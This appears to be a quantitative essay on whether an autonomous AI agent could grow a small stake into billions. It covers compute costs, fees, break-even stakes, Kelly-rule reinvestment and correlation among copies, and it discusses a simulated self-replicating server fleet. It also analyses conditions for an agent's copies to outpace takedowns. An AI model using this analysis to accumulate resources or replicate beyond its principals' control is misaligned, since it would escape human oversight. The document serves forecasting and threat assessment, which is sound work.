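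Companies that rent out GPUs can grow faster by borrowing. Nishball and colleagues report that lenders typically advance 70% to 80% of the hardware's price, but only if Nvidia or a customer with a strong credit rating guarantees the income. They estimate that a leading company pays about 10% a year for loans without a guarantee. Even if an agent could borrow three quarters of the price on those terms, the path that takes 66 years without borrowing would still take 26.

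GPU rents and prices have recently held up better than normal depreciation would imply. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found that rents for every GPU it tracked were 9% to 143% above what a six-year straight-line decline would predict, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The price of a new H100 has also barely moved from the $34,000 that Epoch AI gives for 2022. Rising prices help an owner only on hardware already bought, and they make the next server more expensive. Owners also can't count on the rise continuing. B300 rents fell 7% between October and late November 2026, Freedom Bunker reports, after a new American export rule led operators in Southeast Asia to put their systems up for sale.

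To pay for itself in one month, the $770,000 server would have to earn about $132 per chip-hour after running costs, 18 times the rent. An agent that could earn that much would grow much faster by renting, because the price of one server would rent 80 of them for a week.

### Rented compute and the same work done both ways

An agent that rents compute by the hour or pays token fees can reinvest as soon as its customers pay, so its cycle can last a few days. Its growth depends on its margin and on how much paying work it can find. The table compares a renter and an owner doing the same work on B300 chips. Both bring in $10.79 per chip-hour, which is 1.5 times the rent and gives the renter the same 50% return as in the earlier payment examples. The owner's figures assume the lower purchase price, a four-year hardware life, and the same allowance for running costs and idle time.

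| | Rents by the hour | Owns the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Money tied up per chip | $518 (three days' rent) | $96,250 |
| Profit per chip-hour | $3.60 | $8.63 |
| Share of revenue kept | 33% | 80% |
| Time to get the money back | 3 days | 15 months |
| Time for a million-fold | 102 days | 26 years |

The owner makes more than twice as much profit per hour of work but grows about 90 times more slowly. A high margin on owned hardware is therefore a poor guide to growth, and an agent trying to compound quickly would rent as long as it could find profitable work for its whole stake. Owning becomes attractive when the agent has more money than it can use for that work, because its spare cash is then earning nothing and the cheaper hours raise its profit.

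Contract terms can remove much of the advantage of renting. Amazon charges the whole reservation fee for a Capacity Block at booking. Nishball and colleagues know of only a few specialist GPU clouds that still offer one-year contracts, and some of these require up to 100% payment in advance. TecnoAndroid reports that start-ups increasingly have to commit to three years and pay 30% to 40% up front, which is roughly a year's rent, before they run their first job.

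Suppose the agent prepays a full year of compute and still earns $1.50 for each dollar, spread evenly over the year. Its growth rate g then satisfies

1.5 × (1 − e^(−g)) / g = 1

which gives 0.874 a year. A million-fold takes 15.8 years, compared with 102 days for the agent that pays as it goes.

Hourly compute may also be unavailable. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes on-demand GPUs of every type as sold out in early 2026, and Lambda offers its self-service machines first come, first served. A forecast of three-day cycles therefore depends on someone renting the agent twice as many chips every few days without a long contract.

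### The income of one copy

A copy's hourly income is the price per job, times the jobs it attempts per hour, times the share that succeed, minus what it spends on inference (running the model), on retries and on checking. Write p for the price, n for attempts per hour, s for the success rate, a for the inference cost of one attempt and v for the cost of checking one attempt. Then

income per hour = p·n·s − a·n·s − a·n·(1 − s) − v·n

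The second term is the inference cost of successful attempts, and the third is the cost of attempts that fail and need another try. The copy has to check every attempt because it can't tell beforehand which ones are good.

Qu and colleagues count inference, external tools, cloud hosting, transaction fees and retries among an agent's running costs. They have no separate term for checking the agent's work, which can be the largest cost.

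In a hypothetical example, an agent copy charges $10 per job, makes four attempts an hour, and succeeds on 60% of them. Each attempt costs $1.50 for inference and $0.50 for checking.

| | 60% success | 30% success |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue per hour | $24.00 | $12.00 |
| Inference on successful attempts | $3.60 | $1.80 |
| Inference on failed attempts | $2.40 | $4.20 |
| Checking | $2.00 | $2.00 |
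| Income per hour | $16.00 | $4.00 |
| Return on spending | 200% | 50% |
| Cycles for a million-fold | 12.6 | 34.1 |

Halving the success rate to 30% halves revenue but leaves costs at $8 an hour, so income falls by three quarters. With three-day cycles, the time to grow a million-fold rises from 38 days to 102. Halving the success rate again, to 15%, would reduce revenue to $6 an hour, which is less than the $8 of costs. The break-even success rate is (a + v)/p, or 20% here.

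The example assumes that checking is cheap and always right. Automated tests can come close to this for some programming work, but a person has to check much other work. If a reviewer paid $50 an hour spends six minutes on each attempt, checking costs $5 per attempt instead of $0.50, and the copy with 60% success loses $2 an hour. Even with free inference it would make only $4 an hour. Delivering everything unchecked would save $2 an hour in the original example, but 40% of the copy's customers would receive bad work and many would not come back.

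### What more copies change

Running more copies lets an agent do more jobs at once. Ten copies like the one with the 60% success rate would finish 24 jobs and earn $160 an hour, compared with 2.4 jobs and $16 for one copy, if customers want that many jobs done.

If customers order only 12 jobs an hour, five copies can do all of them. Five more would have no jobs to do but would still cost money on rented chips. Copies can also look for customers, but that time costs as much as time spent on jobs, and the copies may bid against each other for the same work.

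More copies don't speed up a job unless it can be split into independent parts. Otherwise, a job that takes one copy three days still takes three days with a thousand, and the customer takes just as long to approve it and pay. More copies therefore don't shorten the cycle. A growing stake is spent on more copies, and the growth formula already includes them.

The number of copies in a forecast shows how much paid work the forecast assumes is available. A copy that costs $8 an hour to run and is paid three days later ties up $576, so a $1,000 stake supports fewer than two copies. A $1 billion stake would support 1.7 million, which would have to finish 100 million jobs a day at $10 each to keep the same return.

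### How the cost of running agents moves

The cost of running a model on work of a fixed difficulty has been falling quickly. According to SemiAnalysis, new Nvidia chips produce 30 times as many tokens per second on frontier workloads as the previous generation did a year earlier. Renting a B200 costs $5.93 an hour, about 3.5 times the $1.70 an hour for a one-year H100 contract in October 2025. At those rates, each token would cost less than an eighth as much. That saving is probably near the upper end, since the largest models gain most from the new hardware.

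Broader measures show a smaller gain. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity therefore did about 1.8 times as much agent work. Rents also rose over much of that period, with Andreessen Horowitz's data showing increases since January of 35% for H100s and 120% for B200s. If both chips had shared equally in the average gain, agent work would have become about 24% cheaper on a rented H100 and 24% more expensive on a rented B200. This comparison is rough, but an agent that rented its compute in 2026 could easily have gained little from the improvement.

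Total spending on agents has meanwhile risen steeply. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices outside customers pay, was doubling about every month. That growth reflects both more use and more expensive use, so it doesn't show that any particular task costs more. But when tokens get cheaper, people tend to give agents longer and harder jobs, which use many more tokens.

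Long jobs cost more for two reasons. The model processes the job's whole history at each step, so the tokens per step grow as the job goes on, although providers reduce this cost by storing earlier results instead of recomputing them. The agent is also more likely to fail on a longer job. Suppose it succeeds on half of the jobs that take a person five hours, a length that METR calls its time horizon. If it is equally likely to fail in every hour, it succeeds on a quarter of ten-hour jobs and one in 16 twenty-hour jobs. The table assumes that the agent costs $10 per attempt for each hour the job would take a person and that the person charges $100 an hour. It leaves out the cost of checking the agent's work.

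| Length of job | Chance of success | Attempts per success | Agent's cost | Person's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 50% | 2 | $100 | $500 |
| 10 hours | 25% | 4 | $400 | $1,000 |
| 20 hours | 6% | 16 | $3,200 | $2,000 |
| 40 hours | 0.4% | 256 | $102,400 | $4,000 |

The agent is much cheaper for short jobs but far too expensive for long ones. Making inference ten times cheaper would cut the cost of the 40-hour job to $10,240. Doubling the time horizon to ten hours would cut it to $6,400, because the agent would need 16 attempts instead of 256. For jobs well beyond the time horizon, better reliability saves more than a large price cut.

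The assumption of a constant failure rate may be too pessimistic, because an agent that gets through the early part of a job could be less likely to fail later. If the failure rate falls moderately during the job, the 40-hour job takes about 20 attempts and costs $7,800, which is still almost twice the person's price. Splitting the job helps much more. If it divides into eight five-hour pieces and the agent can check each piece before starting the next, it costs $800 plus the cost of checking. Jobs that can't be split or checked along the way remain expensive, and they may be the ones for which customers pay the most.

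### Who keeps the savings from cheaper inference

Cheaper inference raises an agent's margin at first. If the copy that succeeds 60% of the time paid a tenth as much for inference, its costs would fall from $8.00 to $2.60 an hour. At $10 per job, its return would rise from 200% to 823%, and growing its money a million-fold would take 6.2 cycles instead of 12.6. Another cut in the price of inference would do much less, because checking would account for $2.00 of the $2.60.

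But every competitor can rent the same chips or call the same model. If they cut their prices until they earn a 50% return, the job that sold for $10 will sell for about $1.63. The agent then needs 34 cycles, more than it did before inference became cheaper. It also has to find about three times as many jobs for every dollar it spends. An agent could hold its price for longer if it had something its competitors lacked, such as a reputation or a customer who would find it hard to switch.

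Prices don't always fall that fast. SemiAnalysis reports that companies that run models for others, such as Fireworks and Baseten, had widening margins in 2026 while their revenue grew rapidly. These companies were selling during a shortage, and many had already secured chips. An agent starting with $1,000 would be buying during that shortage. When a chip can do more valuable work, its owner can charge more rent, which offsets part of the saving from better software.

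## Operating costs and the smallest stake that can grow

An agent with a good gross margin can still fail to grow, because it also has to pay for hosting in weeks when it sells nothing, pay processing fees on its revenue, and replace lost copies and accounts. Fixed costs such as hosting can use up a small stake but barely affect a large one. Fees, refunds and taxes take roughly the same share at every size. Losing copies or accounts lowers the growth rate, and can end growth if everything depends on one account.

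### Fixed costs and the break-even stake

Fixed costs fall due each period whatever the size of the stake. For an agent they are mainly hosting, subscriptions, and the inference it needs just to check whether there is work to do. If g is the growth rate before these costs and F is their amount per week, the stake K changes at the rate

dK/dt = g·K − F

This is zero when K = F/g, the break-even stake. A larger stake grows, and a smaller one shrinks to nothing. The full solution is

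K(t) = F/g + (K₀ − F/g) · e^(g·t)

so only the part of the starting stake above break-even compounds.

Suppose the stake grows 5% a week before fixed costs, and these are $100 a week. The break-even stake is then $2,000.

| Starting stake | Time to $1 billion, no fixed costs | Time to $1 billion, $100 a week |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 276 weeks | never; gone in 14 weeks |
| $1,900 | 263 weeks | never; gone in 60 weeks |
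| $2,100 | 261 weeks | 322 weeks |
| $3,000 | 254 weeks | 276 weeks |
| $10,000 | 230 weeks | 235 weeks |
| $1 million | 138 weeks | 138 weeks |

An agent with $3,000 takes as long to reach billions as an agent with $1,000 and no fixed costs, because only $1,000 of its stake is above the $2,000 break-even point. An agent with $1,900 loses $5 in its first week and has $1,728 left after 20 weeks. But its losses grow at 5% a week, the same rate as the gains of an agent above break-even, and they use up the rest in the following 40 weeks.

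The break-even stake also depends on the growth rate. With the same $100 a week in fixed costs, an agent growing fast enough to turn $1,000 into $1 billion in 30 days would break even with a stake of $31. At the rate needed to do it in 20 years, the break-even stake would be about $7,550, so $1,000 would not be enough to start. Fixed costs are therefore a much stronger objection to a slow path that starts small than to a claim of growth within weeks.

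The fixed costs of real agents vary widely with their settings. Kilo, which sells hosting for the popular agent framework OpenClaw, puts hosting at $5 to $15 a month. It estimates that an idle agent using a top model costs about another $5 a day, because by default the agent regularly calls the model to check for waiting tasks. Notebookcheck describes one user whose agent sent 120,000 tokens with each check, at $0.75 a time. About 25 checks overnight cost $18.75, a rate of around $250 a week.

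At 5% growth a week, an agent that costs $250 a week to run needs $5,000 to break even. Kilo's idle agent needs about $770, including hosting at the top of the range. With $1,000, Kilo's agent would survive, but the $250 agent would run out of money in less than five weeks. Using a cheaper model for routine checks, or running fewer of them, would lower the break-even stake much further, so a small agent's survival may depend on a setting unrelated to how well it works.

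### Fees, refunds and tax

A fee on revenue comes out of the whole sale, including the part that only repays the agent's costs. If the fee is a share φ of revenue and the gross margin is m, an agent that reinvests everything multiplies its stake in each cycle by

(1 − φ) / (1 − m)

At a 5% margin, a 3% fee takes three fifths of the profit and raises a million-fold from 269 cycles to 663.

| Gross margin | Cycles, no fee | Cycles, 3% fee | Cycles, 15% fee |
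|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 269 | 663 | never |
| 10% | 131 | 184 | never |
| 20% | 62 | 72 | 228 |
| 50% | 19.9 | 20.8 | 26.0 |
| 80% | 8.6 | 8.7 | 9.5 |

A 3% fee lowers the logarithm of the growth factor by the same amount each cycle, whatever the agent's margin, because ln(1 − φ) is a separate term. Fees therefore slow growth most when cycles are short and margins thin. Without fees, an agent with a 5% margin and one-day cycles would take 269 days to grow its stake a million-fold, and so would an agent with a 78.5% margin and 30-day cycles. With a 3% fee, the first takes 663 days and the second 275, because the first pays the fee 30 times as often.

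Card fees often exceed 3%. Stripe's standard American price for an online card payment is 2.9% plus 30 cents, according to PaymentCloud, a competitor. That is 3.2% of a $100 payment, 5.9% of a $10 payment and about a third of a $1 payment. A foreign card adds 1.5% and a currency conversion adds 1%. Stripe's *Pricing built for businesses of all sizes*, a European price list, adds 3.5% to the card fee if the seller wants Stripe to handle sales tax, fraud and disputes. A seller who paid this and had a 5% margin before fees would lose money on any sale with a card fee above 1.5%.

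Bank payments are cheaper than card payments but slower. PaymentCloud gives a fee of 0.8%, capped at $5, for an American direct debit, which takes 5.6 calendar days on average, compared with three for a card payment. For $100 jobs at a 5% margin, the lower fee matters more, and money grows a million-fold in 4.9 years by direct debit and six by card. At a 50% return, speed matters more, and the same growth takes 195 days by direct debit and 111 by card.

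Marketplaces also charge for finding customers. Upwork takes between 0% and 15% of a freelancer's earnings, at a rate fixed for each contract. At 15%, an agent with a 50% return on spending would need 57 cycles instead of 34, which on hourly work would take two years instead of 15 months.

Refunds work like a fee, since the agent has already paid for the compute. An agent that pays a 3% fee and refunds 2% of its sales keeps 95 cents of each dollar, so if its margin before those costs is 5%, its stake doesn't grow. Disputed payments cost more than refunds. NerdWallet's *Stripe Fees* lists a $15 charge for each Visa or Mastercard dispute, so if the agent loses a dispute on one in every hundred $10 jobs, the charges and returned payments take 2.5% of its revenue.

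Taxes on profit are gentler because they can't turn a profit into a loss. An assumed 25% tax lengthens the 5%-margin agent's path from 269 cycles to 357, a much smaller increase than the 3% fee causes. At a 50% margin, the tax slows growth more than the fee does, lengthening the path from 20 cycles to 25.

### Losing copies and accounts

If an agent adds copies at a rate a, as a share of those it has, and loses them at a rate d, then the number of copies N changes at the rate

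dN/dt = (a − d) · N

An agent that adds 10% a week and loses 4% grows 6% a week, so growing a million-fold takes 230 weeks instead of 138. If it loses 10% a week, it stays the same size, however profitable the surviving copies are.

The effect on the stake depends on how much money is lost with each copy. A copy that keeps its own wallet may take its whole share of the stake. If the copies share a wallet, the loss may be limited to prepaid compute and unfinished work. If each lost copy takes a quarter of its share, the same 4% loss rate cuts the stake's growth from 10% a week to only 9%, and the path takes 154 weeks.

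Losses that come all at once are far worse than the average rate suggests. Suppose the agent runs every copy through one account, and each week there is a 4% chance that the provider closes it and the agent loses everything. The expected stake still grows by about 6% a week, but almost no single agent follows that average path. The agent needs 138 weeks at 10% to grow a million-fold, and its chance of lasting that long is 0.96^138, or about one in 280.

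Qu and colleagues name account suspension, limits on the use of a provider's services, and policy changes among the main risks for deployed agents. A fast-growing agent is especially exposed to a suspended payment account. If it spends its whole stake each cycle and then waits three days for its customers' money to clear, the payment company holds nearly everything it owns at the end of each cycle. Even a temporary hold would stop its growth until the company released the money.

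### Two conditions for a self-funding agent

Qu and colleagues reduce the survival of such an agent to two inequalities. The first is the condition from their economic loop, that expected revenue covers running costs, taken over some period such as a week:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

- C_inf is inference, which can be large even for modest jobs. Smith (2026), in *How are AI agents spending your tokens?*, reports that coding agents use about 1,000 times as many tokens as chatting with a model about code, mostly because of the text they read.
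- C_tool is the price of outside tools and services.
- C_cloud is rented servers and storage, the most nearly fixed of the five.
- C_tx is the fees for cryptocurrency transactions. Card fees and marketplace commissions have no term of their own, though they can be much larger.
- C_retry is the overhead from failures and repeated attempts. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had to turn their own skill at a task into a cheap program that could do it for them. The test system stopped 21 of the 60 runs when they used up their token budgets, and eight of those had delivered nothing, although the agents had tools for tracking the budget. These failures are also inference, so the sum has to count them only once.

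The second condition concerns copies. Once the agent can reproduce itself, it persists if new copies appear faster than others remove the old ones:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

The second condition is that a be greater than d. It doesn't involve money, so an agent with a large stake could meet it for months by buying copies that each run at a loss. The first condition alone is not enough, because one closed account can stop a profitable agent that has no copies elsewhere. Together the two conditions describe survival, which is much weaker than growth. An agent whose revenue equals its costs meets the first condition without increasing its stake.

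The first condition doesn't include the size of the stake either. An agent's revenue depends on how much it can spend on work, so in the earlier example an agent with $1,900 fails the condition and an otherwise identical agent with $2,100 meets it.

Timing can also bankrupt an agent that meets the condition on average. In *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), AI models ran online shops for a simulated year, starting with ¥100,000. Each shop cost ¥60 to ¥130 a day, so keeping four open all year would cost at least ¥87,600. The agents had to pay suppliers immediately, while the platform held customers' payments for nine days after shipping. Ten of the 90 runs went bankrupt, two of them on day 17, before any revenue had arrived. Overdrafts occurred on 177 days across all the runs, and on 66 of those the agent had enough money in its platform wallet to cover the shortfall but had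 not moved it to the bank. The simulation did not charge agents for their own inference, a cost that would have made the early weeks harder.

Both inequalities compare averages, so they also leave out variance. *Boundary-Induced Apparent Risk Aversion in Nonergodic Multiplicative Growth* (2026) simulates two stakes that have the same share at risk and receive the same sequence of gains and losses. Only the one that starts far from the level that counts as ruin survives. An agent just above its break-even stake faces a similar risk, since one bad week can push the stake below break-even, where it shrinks. Holding a reserve lowers that risk but leaves less money earning a return.

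Qu and colleagues accept that costs may exceed revenue in the near term, but argue that an agent need not be profitable all the time and could earn in a narrow field or for short periods. Low fixed costs make this plausible. An agent that stopped all inference and paid only Kilo's hosting price could last five and a half to 17 years on $1,000, whereas one that kept making Notebookcheck's status checks would run out in four weeks. But an agent that works one week in four grows only about a quarter as fast.

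### The same costs at $1,000, $1 million and $1 billion

With a $1,000 stake, fixed costs usually matter most. At 5% weekly growth, the agent earns $50 in its first week, so a $100 bill is twice that week's profit. Fees can be just as dangerous if the agent sells small jobs at thin margins. The agent also probably has only one payment account, so a suspension would mean losing the business.

With a $1 million stake, the same $100 is 0.2% of a $50,000 weekly profit. A 3% fee still takes three fifths of a 5% margin, so fees now cost a thin-margin agent far more than hosting does. Fixed costs can become significant again if the agent commits to larger ones. Renting an eight-chip B200 server around the clock at Lambda's price costs about $9,000 a week, which would raise the break-even stake to $180,000. Six such servers would raise it above $1 million. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026)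 gives an AI model a simulated software company with $1 million and no customers. The company pays for computing capacity every day as well as for what its customers use, and the model decides how much to spend on development and support. Even in their best runs, only three of the tested models finished with more than $1 million.

At $1 billion, ordinary fixed costs are negligible, and the main exception is long contracts for compute. At a 5% margin, card fees would take $32 million of a $53 million profit in each cycle, but an agent selling to large customers could collect by direct debit for no more than $5 a payment. Tax would be harder to avoid, and a 25% tax would lengthen the path of an agent with a 50% return from 34 cycles to 43. A frozen account could still stop the agent, and with a whole cycle's revenue in transit, more than $1 billion would be at risk.

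## How much to reinvest when a cycle can lose money

The growth formulas so far assume the same return in every cycle. A real agent's returns would vary, since a customer may refuse to pay or a provider may close an account. The average return then no longer gives the growth rate, and an agent that reinvests all its money every cycle can go broke even if its work is profitable on average.

### Why the average misleads

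Suppose an agent reinvests all its money each cycle, gaining 50% in one cycle and losing 50% in the next. Its average return is zero, but its $1,000 grows to $1,500 and then falls to $750. It would also end with $750 if the loss came first. After ten such pairs of cycles, it has about $56.

Returns multiply, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the quantity to average is the logarithm of the growth factor. If G is the factor by which the stake changes in one cycle, the growth rate that counts is

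g = E[ln G]

where E is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. With equal chances of gaining and losing 50%, g is (ln 1.5 + ln 0.5)/2, or −0.144, a typical loss of 13.4% per cycle. If g is positive, million-fold growth takes 13.816/g cycles.

If an agent can repeatedly make a bet that doubles the money at risk with probability 0.55 and loses it otherwise, each dollar at risk returns $1.10 on average. An agent that stakes everything on each of 20 bets turns $1,000 into $1.05 billion if it wins them all, but the chance of that is 0.55^20, or about six in a million. Otherwise it ends with nothing. The average outcome is still $6,727, nearly seven times the starting sum.

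If the agent stakes only a share f of its money each round, then

g = 0.55 · ln(1 + f) + 0.45 · ln(1 − f)

| Share staked | Rounds for the average stake to grow a million-fold | Rounds for the typical stake |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 5,530 | 6,310 |
| 5% | 2,770 | 3,680 |
| 10% | 1,390 | 2,760 |
| 15% | 930 | 3,700 |
| 20% | 700 | never |
| 50% | 280 | never |
| 100% | 145 | never |

The average improves with each row of the table, but the median path grows fastest at 10% and stops growing just below 20%. After 1,000 rounds at 20%, the median agent has won 550 times and holds $871, while the average over all agents is about $400 billion. A few enormous fortunes account for nearly all of that average.

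Forecasts for a single agent should therefore use the median. Forecasts of whether any of a great many agents might get rich also have to consider the rare winners. If a million agents each started with $1,000 and staked everything they had every round, about six would hold $1 billion each after 20 rounds. Together, the million agents would have started with $1 billion.

### The Kelly rule

The best share comes from finding where the growth rate stops rising. Write p for the chance of winning. The slope of g is zero when

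p / (1 + f) = (1 − p) / (1 − f)

which gives f = 2p − 1, or 10% for the assumed bet. Staking a little more than that adds less growth in the winning rounds than it costs in the losing ones.

The rule comes from *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956), which describes a gambler with a private wire that carries results, with some errors, before the public hears them. Betting everything gives this gambler the highest average wealth, but if he plays indefinitely he goes broke with probability one. Kelly proposed maximising the growth rate instead, and showed that a gambler who does this will eventually get ahead of anyone who always bets some other fixed share, and stay ahead. He measured growth in doublings. With the best stake, the assumed bet yields 0.0072 doublings per round, which is also the amount of information, in bits, that a wire with 55% accuracy carries per message.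 At that rate, the 19.93 doublings in a million-fold increase again take roughly 2,760 rounds.

Kelly justified the logarithm by the arithmetic of reinvestment, without making any claim about how much people value money. In his counterexample, a gambler's wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings, so he should choose the bet with the highest average payoff. The same holds for an agent whose developer takes all its profit and gives it a fixed budget each week.

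For a bet that returns r on each dollar when it wins and loses the dollar otherwise, the best share is

f = p − (1 − p) / r

If the agent keeps only a share b of its winnings but bears all its losses, b·r replaces r in the formula. For example, an agent that hands over a fifth of each win on the 55% bet has an average return of −1%, so the formula gives a negative bet size and the agent should not bet.

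### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson argued for decades, including in *The backward art of investing money*, that Kelly's rule of maximising long-run growth suits only people who value wealth by its logarithm. For them, going from $1,000 to $2,000 is worth exactly as much as going from $1 million to $2 million.

*A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016) describes three investors whom Samuelson used to argue against Kelly capital growth. Tom values wealth by its square root, Dick by its logarithm, and Harriet by minus one divided by it, which makes her the most cautious. Each can buy a stock that turns a dollar into either $4 or 25 cents with equal probability. Tom puts all his money into it, Dick half and Harriet two ninths. None of them has made a mistake, and they would still choose differently if they played for longer.

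On the assumed 55% bet, the same preferences lead Harriet to stake 5%, Dick 10% and Tom 20%. Tom knows that his money typically will not grow, but he accepts this because the rare outcomes in which he becomes extremely rich are worth enough to him.

Recent work supports Samuelson on this point. *The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner, 2025) studies people who choose once how to invest over a very long period. For almost all attitudes to risk, the best choice depends on runs of good or bad luck so unusual that they almost never happen. The paper takes no position on whether people ought to care about such outcomes.

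Ziemba accepts Samuelson's theoretical points, but his reply draws on Harry Markowitz, who founded modern portfolio theory. Markowitz argued that if the growth-maximising investor is certain to pull ahead eventually and stay ahead, it is reasonable to say that this investor does better in the long run, even though nobody with a finite life is obliged to invest that way. He also showed that the rule is the best one in the long run for people who care about the rate of growth they achieve rather than the final sum.

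Others trace the logarithm to the way gains accumulate. *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* argues that Daniel Bernoulli, who proposed valuing money by its logarithm in the eighteenth century, had unknowingly replaced the average over many gamblers with the growth of one gambler's wealth over time. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* tested this on people, who came close to maximizing the average logarithm of their wealth when gains multiplied and close to maximizing their average wealth when gains added up. This is evidence against a fixed attitude to risk, but it doesn't refute Samuelson, whose claim was about what follows from a given attitude.

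Much of this dispute doesn't matter for a forecast, because Samuelson's objection is about what share an agent should reinvest, and the typical growth rate at a given share doesn't depend on the agent's preferences. An agent built to maximise its average wealth would stake everything each round and almost certainly go broke.

A simulation that Ziemba reports also shows the drawback of following Kelly's rule. Each of its 1,000 runs started with $1,000 and consisted of 700 bets, each with an average gain of 14%. The bets had different odds, and the simulation staked either the Kelly share on each one or half that share.

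| | Kelly share | Half the Kelly share |
|---|---|---|
| Average final wealth | $48,135 | $13,069 |
| Median final wealth | $17,269 | $8,043 |
| Worst result | $18 | $145 |
| Runs that ended above $1,000 | 870 | 954 |
| Runs that ended above $100,000 | 166 | 1 |

One run lost 98% of its money despite 700 favourable bets. Halving the share bet each time cut the median result by more than half, but it also reduced the number of runs that failed to make a profit from 130 to 46.

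### Ruin, and why small stakes are exposed

In theory an agent that always stakes a fixed share can never reach zero, since it always keeps the rest. Real purchases have a minimum size. The classic problem of gambler's ruin covers the case in which the bet stays the same size while the gambler's money shrinks. If an agent with k units bets one unit at a time on the 55% bet, its chance of ever going broke is

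(0.45 / 0.55)^k

| Starting stake, in units of the smallest bet | Chance of ever going broke |
|---|---|
| 2 | 67% |
| 5 | 37% |
| 10 | 13% |
| 20 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 2 in a billion |

Two agents with the same skill and the same $1,000 can therefore have very different prospects. If the smallest job costs $10 in compute, ruin is practically impossible. If it costs $200, the agent can fund only five jobs at the start and goes broke more than a third of the time. Its first bet is also 20% of its money, and its money wouldn't grow if it kept betting that share, so it needs early wins to make $200 a smaller share.

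Large models make this worse. A day on Lambda's eight-chip server costs $1,284, so an agent would need about $12,800 to keep that purchase to 10% of its stake. Ziemba notes that a careful Kelly bettor rounds each bet down to whole units and stops when the right bet is smaller than one unit, but an agent that stops betting still has to pay its fixed costs.

Fixed costs also ruin an agent sooner, when its stake falls to the break-even level. For small bets, the chance that a stake ever falls to a fraction x of its starting size is about x^(2g/σ²), where σ² is the variance of ln G in one round. On the 55% bet, this is roughly x at the Kelly share and x³ at half that share. An agent that starts at twice its break-even stake would therefore have about a 50% chance of falling back to it at the Kelly share, or 12% at half. The formula leaves out the fixed costs, which would raise both figures.

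### Whether more copies spread the risk

Running many copies can greatly reduce the risk if their results are independent and they share their money. Dividing a sum equally among independent, identical investments leaves the average gain unchanged and minimizes the variance, as Samuelson noted in *General Proof that Diversification Pays* (1967).

When returns multiply, a smaller variance also means faster growth. Peters and Adamou (2015), in *An evolutionary advantage of cooperation*, showed that partners who repeatedly pool and share their resources outgrow similar individuals who don't, because pooling reduces the fluctuations that slow long-run growth. *Cooperation dynamics in the networked geometric Brownian motion* (2019) shows that with N partners the random swings shrink by a factor of √N, so as N rises the growth rate approaches that of the average outcome.

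The table applies this to copies that split a shared stake equally, each make their own 55% bet, and pool the results after every round. The correlation measures how much the copies win and lose together, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always the same result).

| Copies | Correlation of results | Best share of the stake, in total | Rounds for a million-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 10% | 2,760 |
| 10 | 0 | 90% | 290 |
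| 100 | 0 | practically all | 152 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 46% | about 600 |
| 100 | 0.77 | 13% | about 2,100 |
| 100 | 1 | 10% | 2,760 |

With a hundred independent copies, the number of rounds needed is within 5% of the 145 that a guaranteed 10% return would take. A steady return can therefore be a fair assumption for an agent that does many small jobs. The copy in the earlier example, with four attempts an hour and a 60% success rate, makes 288 attempts in three days. If failures are independent, its revenue typically varies by only about 5% from one cycle to the next.

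Copies of one model are unlikely to fail independently. They have the same training, so if one misunderstands a job, the others will probably fail at it too. With correlation ρ between their results, N copies are equivalent to only N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, a number that never exceeds 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.77, a hundred copies are equivalent to 1.3 independent ones.

That figure comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The errors of two models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The correlation may be different for losses on paid work, so the table's last rows are illustrations. But copies of a single model would presumably be more alike than these models, which came from three different companies.

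Evidence from other tasks is similar. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% by chance. Pairs from the same company and more accurate pairs agreed more often. Better models might therefore make fewer mistakes but share more of them. The paper also cites work that found little variety in the code a single model writes, even with different prompts and randomness settings.

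Correlated mistakes also weaken checking. A copy that reviews another copy's work may accept an error because it would have made the same one. When Kim and colleagues used models as judges, the judges overrated models less accurate than themselves by marking shared wrong answers as correct. Asking more models doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote didn't always select that answer.

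Bad luck can also persist from one cycle to the next, since a fall in demand may last for months. Eden and colleagues note that persistent shocks work like a smaller number of independent draws. If an agent with one-day cycles has 30 bad days in a row from the same fall in demand, it has in effect made one large losing bet.

### A simulated fleet that copies itself

*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* is a rare attempt to run a fleet of self-copying servers over a long period, though only in simulation against a replica market. Each server cost €98 per 30 days. Every twelve hours, a server checked whether it could extend its lease or pay for a copy, and it could copy itself only if enough money remained for about three more months of rent. A server about to expire sent its remaining money to the richest server still running.

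One run began with €10,000 and no income. The first server and its descendants produced 33 servers within 25 days. The first of them expired on day 49, and all had gone by day 153. The money paid for about 3,060 days of rent, so a single server that never copied itself could have lasted more than eight years. Counting copies is a poor way to measure whether an agent is growing, because here the number of copies rose quickly while the stake only shrank.

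In another run, which lasted 510 simulated days, the servers received an income. There were 268 births and 190 deaths, and after an initial climb the population stayed between about 40 and 80. The income was ten times the rent because the replica payment network lost about half of the payouts. The researchers' workstation could run only about 60 servers reliably, so they suspended the income whenever the population reached 60 and resumed it at 40.

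*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* attributes the fleet's survival to a minority of servers. The simulation divided income unevenly and at random. Servers that received a large share early could afford to copy themselves repeatedly, and their copies replaced the rest. Most servers lasted less than 80 days, partly because payments paused, even though the average server's income was far above its rent while payments were arriving.

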